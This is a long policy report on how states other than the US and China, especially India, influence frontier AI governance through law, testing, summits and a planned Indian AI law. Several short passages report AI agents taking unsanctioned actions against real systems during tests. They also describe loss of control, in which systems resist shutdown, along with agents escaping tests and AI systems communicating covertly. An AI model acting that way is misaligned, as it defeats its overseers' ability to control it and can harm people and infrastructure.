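# How states other than the United States and China shape the governance of advanced AI and catastrophic risk

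## What a state without a leading AI company can influence

The governance of advanced AI consists of the laws, tests, export controls, treaties and informal understandings that governments use to try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems. The United States and China have the most influence over it because nearly all the companies that build such systems are American or Chinese. Their decisions affect more than 190 other states. Some of these states have markets that the companies want to sell in, make a part that every large data centre needs, or have nuclear weapons. British government testers examine leading models before their public release. None of these states can decide what the next generation of models will be like, but several can affect how companies test and sell them, and a few can affect whether AI makes a war more likely.

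### Frontier models and the risks they carry

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines general-purpose models as those that show significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. California's Senate Bill 53, of 2025, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Californian threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models but, by outside estimates of their computing power, stay below the threshold.

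Where a model is trained matters because the model acquires its abilities during training, and every product built on it inherits them. Governments elsewhere encounter such models only after training, and have to govern them even though, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they can neither license nor tax the companies that made them.

Loss of control is one of three kinds of catastrophic risk that bear on what these governments do. It occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and resists correction or shutdown. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. These events were far from catastrophic,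 but they show that such behaviour happens outside thought experiments.

Another risk is misuse, in which a person or government uses a model to help with a cyberattack or with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The victims may live far from both the developer and the attacker.

The third risk is that AI makes war more likely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes how this could happen in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendation unless someone has settled in advance which decisions people must make. Liao concedes that nobody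 has yet worked out many concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war, so the evidence is thinner than for the other two risks. A modest AI system inside a nuclear early-warning network would be enough to create this risk, so India and Russia can directly affect it even if their companies can't build frontier models.

### The size of the gap

Private investors put nearly $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to the Stanford AI Index figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The figure for China, $12.4 billion, understates Chinese spending because it leaves out much state-directed funding. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU, the richest power outside the United States and China, opened a tender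 in July 2026 for up to seven large AI data centres, or "gigafactories". If all €30 billion in public and private money arrives, the programme will total about a twentieth of what those five companies may spend in a single year.

The number of models each country produces looks less lopsided. Using the research organisation Epoch AI's list of notable models, South Korea's science ministry counts 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. But "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and Brookings does not rate the Korean models as equal to the best American and Chinese ones.

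A national AI project can still depend on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Because Nvidia is American, the project remains exposed to American export law. American policy could also limit which data centres are built abroad. On 20 November 2026, Donald Trump said at a press conference that his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The remark is not yet a rule, but taken literally it would put in doubt projects such as the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi.

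Countries that depend on US models can lose access to them because of a US government decision, as happened in June 2026. An export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including customers in allied countries, until the government lifted the controls.

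### Six levers

A state has a lever if it holds something that a frontier developer or the developer's government wants or fears. There are roughly six such levers.

The most familiar form of influence is *law and market access*. A government lets developers sell a model to its citizens only if they meet safety requirements, as the EU does with its extra duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Whether such a rule helps anyone outside the EU depends on what companies must change to comply. After the EU's data-protection law, firms rebuilt their data systems and then had no reason to maintain a weaker version for other markets. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that AI is different because a developer can keep the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for its European customers. Iradukunda, whom they also cite, answers that the safety measures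 in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would cost too much. Christoph partly agrees, making an exception for frontier models, where a required safeguard may force a change to the model if the EU specifies it early enough. A rule therefore has some chance of protecting people abroad if it governs how a model behaves, but very little if it only requires paperwork.

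*Inputs to chips and data centres* give a few states some influence over AI hardware, though the United States could limit it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and companies in Japan, South Korea and other European countries supply optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory on which American industry depends. But American rules already cover some foreign chip-making equipment that contains American technology, and Brookings expects that Washington could respond to an independent effort by these states with new conditions on processors and cloud contracts, or by using its security relationships. Brookings advises these states not to use their supplies as leverage, and to rely instead on mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides.

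*Testing capacity* gives a state influence if it has access to AI systems and the skill to test them. In Britain's nineteen recorded events, for example, the government found out how an AI agent behaves without relying on the developer's account. Government testing institutes usually cannot order anyone to fix the problems they find.

*Convening and votes in international bodies* let a government influence who attends and what they discuss, as India did when it hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It helps to join negotiations early. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its convention on AI, none of them from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the negotiators had finished the text. The great powers also compete for members, which gives small states bargaining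 power. Kazakhstan has signed up to both Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026.

Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in a declaration on nuclear risk in Shenzhen in November 2026 because of Russia's military and nuclear force. A state's arsenal makes its decisions about AI in weapons and warning systems a concern for everyone else, but it gives the state no influence over how a company trains a model.

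*Expertise* belongs to people more than to governments. Canada has no frontier developer, but the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned at the first AI safety summit in 2023.

A government that can influence AI may want to use that influence for goals other than reducing catastrophic risk. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four routes to more national control over AI: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using systems from several countries. All four help a country secure its supply and decide how its people use AI, but none by itself makes a frontier model safer. Schwab and colleagues remark that many governments consider getting a fair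 share of AI's benefits more pressing than managing its risks. An active AI strategy is therefore weak evidence that a country is doing anything about catastrophic risk.

### Who counts as a middle power

Writers on AI tend to call these states *middle powers* but disagree about which states qualify. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition, but they typically rank states by material and military capability, regional influence and conduct in multilateral institutions, and give some weight to how a state describes itself. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, uses the term more narrowly for the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues think wealth is the wrong test because it leaves out states whose rules matter. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the group's sample,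 and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Schwab and colleagues instead define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy. It hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate models at the point of development, but it has enough of a market, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate.

Whether India counts as a middle power depends on the definition. It falls outside Leicht's group because of its income per head. It easily meets Schwab and colleagues' test because it has no frontier developer and a market of more than 1.4 billion people. Under the older usage, it is either a middle power or something larger, depending on how much weight one gives its nuclear weapons.

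Russia does not fit neatly into any category of state. It is not among the most advanced economies. It has no frontier developer, but the leading American companies do not offer their models there, so a Russian safety condition on those models would have no effect. Russia is also a great power in the older sense of the term, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council with one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

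For questions about frontier AI, a *middle power* is most usefully defined roughly as Schwab and colleagues do, as a state or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, resource or diplomatic position that gives it influence over AI. Russia qualifies only if its Security Council veto and nuclear arsenal count as a diplomatic position. An *emerging power* is a non-Western state whose economic, military or technological weight is large or likely to grow, such as India, Russia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia or the UAE. India and the UAE fit both definitions, while Britain and Norway are only middle powers.

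### What Washington and Beijing settle between themselves

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ChinaTechNews quotes both countries' texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They are nearly identical, but the Chinese text uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI", although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to use the new term.

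The channel has been slow to follow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days later VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the incident mechanism was not yet operational and that senior officials still communicated largely through direct contact. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout contained a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but they announced no major breakthrough.

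Bessent is the only source for another understanding from Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version is much broader, since it would cover a single air-defence missile, while the second might not cover a drone strike. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

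Other governments are not part of the talks between the United States and China on AI incidents. If an AI agent from an American laboratory damaged Brazil's power grid, the channel as announced would carry a warning to Beijing but has no provision for warning Brasília. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners, including India, the UAE and Britain. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the infrastructure behind it, VOA reports. Incident warnings and the exchange of testing methods, which bear more directly on catastrophic risk, remained on the agenda with China. A day after the declaration, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese firms' use of American chips in third countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace,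 fragile truce*. Some of those countries now host machines under a rule they did not write. Brookings describes the danger for middle powers as dependence on decisions that others make, and exclusion from the talks on incidents would create the same problem for safety.

Outside those talks, the assets of six states look roughly like this:

| Lever | India | Russia | Britain | UAE | Netherlands | Norway |
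|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and market access | Very large market; voluntary guidelines | Little hold on US developers | Mid-sized market | Small market | Through the EU AI Act | Through the European Economic Area |
| Inputs to chips and data centres | Engineers; data-centre sites | Energy and metals | Chip design | Capital, energy, data-centre sites | ASML's lithography machines | Hydropower; sovereign wealth fund |
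| Testing capacity | Young safety institute | Little visible | AI Security Institute | Limited | Mainly through EU bodies | Limited |
| Convening and votes | New Delhi summit; BRICS | Security Council veto; BRICS | Security Council veto; first AI safety summit | Pax Silica and BRICS | Vote in the EU | Joint call with Finland |
| Military and nuclear force | Nuclear arsenal | One of the two largest nuclear arsenals | Nuclear arsenal | Regional forces | NATO member | NATO member |
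| Expertise | Large pool of engineers | Mathematics; arms control | Government testers; universities | Mostly from abroad | Chip engineering | Small research community |

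## India at home: from voluntary guidelines to a planned AI law

For more than three years, the Indian government held that the country needed no AI law. It told Parliament so in April 2023, although Carnegie India (2024) describes officials as wavering since 2022 between leaving AI alone and intervening. According to Hindustan Times, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in the IT ministry, repeated the position in December 2025. Ten months later his minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced plans for a law. Whether the law can reduce catastrophic risk depends on what India can test and enforce, and on whether it covers models that Indians use but do not build.

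### Money, chips and models

The government launched its main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in 2024 with a budget of more than ₹10,300 crore (a crore is ten million), according to Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI's $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push*. That is about $1.1 billion at late-2026 exchange rates. The five American companies with the largest building plans will probably spend that much in less than a day of 2026. Tech Policy Press reports that the government disbursed less than 4% of the approved budget in the Mission's first two years.

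Cheap computing is the Mission's most visible service. In August 2025 it offered start-ups and researchers about 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models). By June 2026 the pool had grown to more than 45,000, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026), written by a fellow of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. ISPP's *India's AI Push* (2026) reports that users pay ₹65 (about 70 US cents) an hour. The Mission may have been able to list so many chips while spending so little because not all of them are in use.

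The size of the pool is a limited guide to India's distance from the frontier. If every chip were as fast as Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip, and one group could run all 45,000 together at 40% of their rated speed, it would need roughly two months to perform the 10²⁶ operations that make a model "frontier" under California's law. But many groups share the pool, and none has the money to use it that way.

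The Mission has chosen 12 organisations to develop Indian models, by Mint's count. In December 2026 the government committed $21 million to one of them, Soket AI, which was nearly 78% of the company's first funding round. Sarvam AI, the best funded of the start-ups that Mint describes, raised $234 million in June from investors led by the Indian company HCLTech. Kashyap Kompella, a technology consultant, compares Soket's funding with the $1 billion that Safe Superintelligence, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's start-up, raised in 2024 when it had ten employees. Some of these companies may build useful models for Indian languages, but these sums are too small to pay for a frontier model.

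India has many people who could work on AI but relatively little money to invest in it. The Mission and related schemes support more than 500 doctoral fellows and about 13,000 other students. In August 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a target of training ten million young people in AI skills within a year. Training on that scale produces users and developers, but it does not supply the much smaller number of specialists with access to the most capable models who are needed for safety testing.

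Indian companies already use AI widely. Vaishnaw lists banks, manufacturers, insurers and service firms among the rapid adopters. Since most of the Mission's models are still in development, much of this use probably depends on foreign ones. Anthropic's Indian customers lost access to two of its models in June 2026, when the company suspended them worldwide because of an American export order.

### The Guidelines of November 2025

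On 5 November 2025 the IT ministry released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote the guidelines after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions.

The committee adapted its seven principles, or *sutras*, from a report on AI in finance by a committee of India's central bank. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, systems that users and regulators can understand, and safety together with resilience and sustainability. Most of these would fit any country's AI strategy. "Innovation over restraint" matters more because it means that regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution when all else is equal.

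India would govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Each regulator would supervise AI in its own sector, as the Reserve Bank of India would in banking. The committee saw no need for a separate statute "given the current assessment of risks", because existing laws cover many harms. A person who impersonates someone with a deepfake can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. The data-protection act applies to companies that train models on personal data without consent.

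The committee did find gaps in these laws. The Information Technology Act of 2000 defines "intermediary" broadly enough to include a cyber café, but it is unclear how the definition applies to a system that generates its own text. This matters because the act shields intermediaries from liability for other people's content. The committee also wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because AI models that read medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus.

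These fixes make sense where a harm has an identifiable victim and falls within some regulator's field, but they are poorly suited to the dangers of frontier models. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen has that ability whatever sector it is used in, so no sectoral regulator is clearly responsible for it. The committee also wanted a risk framework based on empirical evidence of harm in India. That is reasonable for biased hiring software, but a catastrophe leaves no such evidence until it has happened. The committee used "systemic risk" to mean disruptions to the AI supply chain from market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation, whereas in the EU the term triggers extra duties for the most capable models.

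Loss of control is one of the committee's six categories of risk. In a passage on the future, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* warn that highly autonomous agents "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance". The committee feared that advanced systems might create covert ways to communicate with one another, run disinformation campaigns together and cause a "disruptive loss of control". It recommended monitoring, audit trails and human review at critical decision points. It suggested automatic circuit breakers where a machine acts too fast for a person to supervise it, as in high-speed trading.

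None of these recommendations is binding. One is to "require" human oversight in critical infrastructure, but a regulator with powers under another law would have to write the requirement. The committee hoped that companies would adopt safeguards voluntarily in return for government certification, technical help or access to regulatory sandboxes (trials under relaxed rules), and it expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured. It also proposed a national database to which companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. In December 2025 the government maintained that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" (Press Information Bureau, 2025), but that is true only where a sectoral regulator already has a rule and enforces it.

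The committee favoured what Indian officials call a *techno-legal* approach, in which engineers build a legal requirement into the system itself. India's data-sharing architecture, DEPA, works this way in finance, where data moves only with a digital token that records the customer's consent. The committee considered a version for AI training that would make the use of personal data easier to audit. It conceded that the method could do little about a model's effects after training. This is a serious limit for frontier models, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

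To coordinate all this, the committee proposed a small AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators under the government's principal scientific adviser, and a separate committee of technical and policy experts to advise it. According to Mint, the ministry set up both bodies in April 2026 and renamed the group the AI Governance and Economic Group.

Regulators have since gone beyond what the voluntary framework required. In February the ministry added duties on deepfakes to its rules for online platforms, and in June the central bank published draft guidance on the risks of models in finance. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a blueprint in May for dealing with AI-assisted cyber threats and followed it in November with guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems.

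The telecom regulator's draft of 30 October comes closest to addressing the problem of agents. According to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports of AI Harm* (2026), telecom companies would record AI incidents, including those during testing, on a four-level severity scale and report those in the top two levels to the regulator. A company would also be responsible for the results of any AI system it bought from an outside vendor. India could therefore gain some influence over foreign models through the Indian companies that deploy them. The weakness is that a telecom company might be responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

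### The AI Safety Institute

In November 2025 Ravindran's committee gave most of the technical work to an AI Safety Institute it called "recently established". The institute was to test AI systems, draft standards, study emerging risks, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of such institutes. Enforcement would stay with the sectoral regulators.

A year later it was still hard to say how much of the institute existed. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), listed it among the institutions the committee had recommended establishing. A month later the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work, connecting universities, start-ups, industry and government bodies through a "hub-and-spoke model". On 29 July the government said that the institute "was being established",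 according to the Mumbai lawyer Prashant Mali in the Free Press Journal. On 24 November officials described a safety institute as only under consideration, according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*.

The accounts fit together best if the institute is so far mostly a network of projects under the IndiaAI Mission, and officials are now discussing a permanent organisation. Either way, it is not a statutory regulator. Mali points out that it cannot license frontier models, order a shutdown or compensate victims. Britain's institute has similar limits, but India's has no comparable record of testing.

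The Mission has supported 13 projects on "responsible AI", by Mint's count, on subjects such as reducing bias, explaining the decisions of AI systems and detecting deepfakes. These subjects matter in a country that wants to use AI in welfare and lending, but none of these three concerns whether a model can help someone build a weapon or will resist being switched off. Mint gives numbers for fellowships and student laboratories but no staff or budget figure for the institute. The only benchmarking effort it mentions is a health-ministry platform for evaluating medical AI. Officials told NDTV that they still wanted to develop general standards for testing the safety of models.

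A commentary in ThePrint faults the way India staffs its technology programmes, arguing that the IndiaAI Mission lacks permanent technical staff with decision-making authority like those at DARPA, the American defence research agency. The criticism is of the Mission as a whole, but it is especially relevant to safety testing. Testers need to stay long enough to learn how successive models behave, and a developer is unlikely to give early access to a model to an office whose staff and mandate keep changing.

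### "No reason we should pause"

In September 2026, warnings from inside OpenAI and Anthropic led to calls for a slowdown, and reporters asked the IT ministry whether India would slow down too. Ministry sources replied on 21 September that India had no reason to pause its research because it was not working at the frontier, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They said the problem was arising with frontier models, while India had intended from the start to build applications and models that would work for its own people. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) similarly said that wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for India than an existential threat.

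This answer is right about Indian research. Stopping Soket or Sarvam would make no frontier model safer and would leave India more dependent on foreign suppliers. But the calls for a pause were about frontier models, so the answer doesn't address what India should do about models that other countries build.

Mali replies that India may not be building frontier models, "but India can certainly become the victim of one". Evidence from the summer supports him, since nothing in principle would have stopped one of the agents in the July disclosures from reaching a bank in Mumbai. The Free Press Journal reports that finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman also warned around this time that advanced systems could be used for cyberattacks, fraud and election interference.

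The ministry sources did not really deny the exposure. They said, when asked about agents that go beyond their tasks, that India's cyber-incident rules already covered such events and that the ministry was tightening the requirements for when reports are due and what they contain. Such reports help once someone in India has noticed the damage, but neither they nor the planned US-Chinese incident channel would give India a warning from the foreign laboratory where the problem began.

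In *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a Business Standard column for Gandhi's birthday, Ajay Kumar goes further than Mali. He accepts that development and productivity are India's more immediate needs, but argues that countries outside the United States and China cannot simply accept decisions about a technology that could end human life. He proposes capability thresholds under which developers must produce more evidence before deployment the more a system can do on its own, roughly as laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. For the government to enforce these thresholds, the IndiaAI Mission would have to invest in testing and in research on how models work internally.

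Mali's list includes compulsory evaluation of frontier models, human override, mandatory incident reports and insurance for high-risk autonomous systems. He also recommends Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, which limits in advance the tools and data an agent can reach and the actions it can take without a person's approval. In one Singaporean government deployment, only internal staff used the coding agents at first, on low-risk systems and without external tools. India could copy this without frontier capability of its own, because the organisation that deploys an agent decides what it can access.

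The critics are right about India's exposure, but the thresholds, overrides and limits on tools they propose address only part of it. These measures protect Indians from systems that Indian organisations choose to deploy. They do little against a criminal abroad who uses a model to attack an Indian power company, or an agent that escapes from a test in California, since neither needs permission to enter the Indian market. India needs strong cyber defences, early warnings from foreign developers and governments, and safeguards in the model itself to protect against those dangers. It could help secure the safeguards by making them a condition of sale, if the developer then changed the model for all its customers to keep the Indian market. India's large market gives it a better chance of achieving this than most countries have, but it has not yet tried.

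### The planned law

On 8 October, less than three weeks after the ministry's sources had seen no reason to pause, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reports that the paper would form the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* reports that he named AI safety, deepfakes, psychological risks, skills and inclusive development as subjects, and that he expected technology companies to take much of the responsibility for preventing harm.

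Vaishnaw explained the change at a conference in Delhi on 23 October. According to Hindustan Times, he said AI's risks had "crossed a threshold" and now called for a law. He did not say which risks had crossed the threshold or how he had measured them. He said humans must control agents, models, outcomes and processes, and need "some equivalent of stopping things" that escape their control. He wanted "globally aligned" rules and cited the nuclear industry, where countries had agreed on common principles, as a model. He gave no details of the law's scope, regulator or penalties.

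The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a government can decline to pause its own research and still regulate what companies sell and use. Vaishnaw had said on 17 September, before his ministry's sources spoke, that regulation plays a role in every new technology. But the government no longer believed that existing laws and voluntary measures would be enough.

"Stopping things" needs a technical definition before it can become a legal duty. In NDTV's *AI Consultation Paper* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, says an operator must be able to block an agent's new requests to other software, revoke its access, cancel its pending jobs and see what it has already done. Stopping an agent does not undo its actions, so he also wants audit trails, recovery procedures and tests of the controls while the agent is in the middle of a task. An Indian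 bank could meet such a duty for an agent on its own systems, but no Indian operator could use it to shut down a model that runs in a foreign data centre for someone else.

Officials soon made the plan sound more modest. An official at MeitY, the IT ministry, told Hindustan Times that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone", and that sectoral regulators should go ahead where the risks are greater (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*). The consultation paper was still to cover who should regulate AI, how to assign responsibility for harm and what safeguards to require.

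Later reports disagree about how far the work had gone. On 16 November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources who said that a draft law was in its final stages and that the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. They expected a 60-day consultation and possibly a bill in Parliament's Budget Session. Eight days later, officials told NDTV that the consultation paper was still under internal review. It would go next to other ministries and then to the public, and the government would start drafting legislation only after that. The officials said the aims were to support AI development, fix problems in existing laws, create a liability framework and set testing standards. They preferred to use current rules where possible and to avoid an entirely new regime for AI.

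The second account is more detailed and fits later events better, but the first contains the more important idea for catastrophic risk, which is safety requirements for the most powerful models. Such requirements would break with India's 2025 principle of regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and they would apply mainly to foreign products. Given the present state of its safety institute, India would need either to build testing capacity quickly or to accept results from an institute such as Britain's.

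Indian specialists disagree about how quickly the country should regulate AI. NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that India's approach to technology regulation has been cautious and therefore late, and that the existing rules for online platforms can only be a stopgap because they don't cover everyone who uses AI. Kazim Rizvi, who runs the think tank The Dialogue, thinks the government is right to take its time. He argues that sectoral regulators are already responding to the risks they see, and that their experience will show where a law is needed. His argument is good for investment advice, where the regulator now makes advisers tell clients how far they use AI and holds them responsible for the decision. It is much weaker for a danger that no sectoral regulator can observe in its own field.

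The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which also mentions worldwide concern about AI and encryption. In September the ministry's sources had treated frontier models as a problem for the countries that build them, but progress in those models was now delaying an Indian law. A 60-day consultation that opened the next day would last until February. The Budget Session usually runs from around the end of January to early April, so the government would have only a few weeks to read the responses, settle the text and introduce a bill.

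## India abroad: the New Delhi summit and the claim to speak for developing countries

At the start of 2026 the Indian government relied on voluntary measures at home and asked other governments to do much the same. From 16 to 21 February it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the first in a developing country. India wanted the discussion to start from the many countries that use AI rather than the few that build it. More governments endorsed the summit's declaration than had endorsed any earlier declaration in the series, but the text contains almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

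### Who came and what they endorsed

*For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), reports that the New Delhi summit drew about 600,000 visitors and 22 heads of state or government. Millennium Post's *AI for All* puts the number of participating countries at about 118.

The organisers published the declaration a day late, on 21 February, to collect more signatures, according to an AFP report, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers, made up of 90 states, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Some accounts wrongly describe all 92 as countries. This was the first summit declaration that the United States, China and Russia all endorsed. Ukraine,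 Israel and Iran are also on the list.

India's claim to speak for developing countries looks weaker in Africa. Only 12 of the continent's 54 states endorsed the declaration, and Nigeria and South Africa did not.

The American signature was the most surprising. The United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris, and on 20 February the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He could accept the declaration a day later because it imposes no obligations. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text, and most paragraphs end with the signatories "taking note" of a platform, a playbook or a set of principles.

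Some of these may still be useful. The Global AI Impact Commons collects AI projects that have worked somewhere and lists the money, staff and technology each needed. One entry describes a system from Indian courtrooms that its developers are now piloting in Africa. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and organisations support a separate charter on wider access to AI resources. That is little more than a quarter of the number that support the declaration.

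Thirteen AI companies made their own promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, along with the Indian companies Sarvam AI and Soket. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. This second promise could help prevent misuse, because a safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English may fail in another language, but its stated purpose was to make models more reliable and accessible. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies addressed catastrophic risk much more directly, by promising to define in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable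 and not to deploy a model that exceeded it.

### Catastrophic risk in four declarations

The summit declarations have moved steadily away from safety, at least in their vocabulary. The counts of "AI safety" below come from Singh and colleagues.

| Summit | Mentions of "AI safety" | Endorsers | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 states and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 states and the EU | India, China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa |
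| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 states, the EU and a UN fund | South Africa, Nigeria |

Counting a phrase is a crude measure of concern, but the substance of the statements changed in the same direction. At Bletchley, governments warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, intentional or not. Governments and companies there also agreed that states should test new models before release. In Seoul, a smaller group called for more safety institutes and a network to connect them. The Paris statement was mainly about sustainability, human rights and inclusion.

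The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". In the closest passage, the signatories agree that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of secure systems, industry-led voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation. The text names none of the dangers, from misinformation to new pathogens, that AFP said it was cautious about.

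The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to EU governments on 10 February, already contains the security paragraph in its final form. Any bargaining over this wording therefore took place before the summit opened, and the extra day in February added signatures without changing the paragraph.

Safety had a larger place in the preparatory work. One of the summit's seven working groups, "Safe and Trusted AI", proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of methods for testing and deploying AI in developing countries. The declaration includes a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project.

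### Why India put access first

The case for India's agenda starts from problems that poorer countries share, such as overstretched hospitals, uneven schooling and harvests vulnerable to the climate. An AI tool that helps one country with these problems could help others, but Singh and colleagues say that countries rarely learn from each other's projects and that many projects never get past a trial. For the governments of poorer countries, who owns computing power and which languages a model works in are practical questions, and the earlier summits had spent little time on either.

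India had national reasons too. Raja Mohan (2026), in *Modi and Trump, in different ways, reshape global discourse on AI*, a column in The Indian Express, argues that Prime Minister Narendra Modi sought the summit to make India a central player in the debate and to win international support for its technological growth. Modi had quick success with the second aim, as companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment around the summit, including $110 billion over seven years from the Indian conglomerate Reliance. Raja Mohan also thinks India and the United States wanted much the same thing, since both governments believed that the future belonged to the countries that deployed AI most ambitiously, and both preferred voluntary safeguards. He adds that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia had made binding global rules nearly impossible anyway.

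Singh and colleagues judge the result favourably, arguing that India showed a developing country could set the terms of a major technology negotiation and get broad agreement to them, and that later hosts would find it hard to go back. India, Brazil and South Africa had all been missing from the Seoul declaration, which left a gap in the representation of developing countries.

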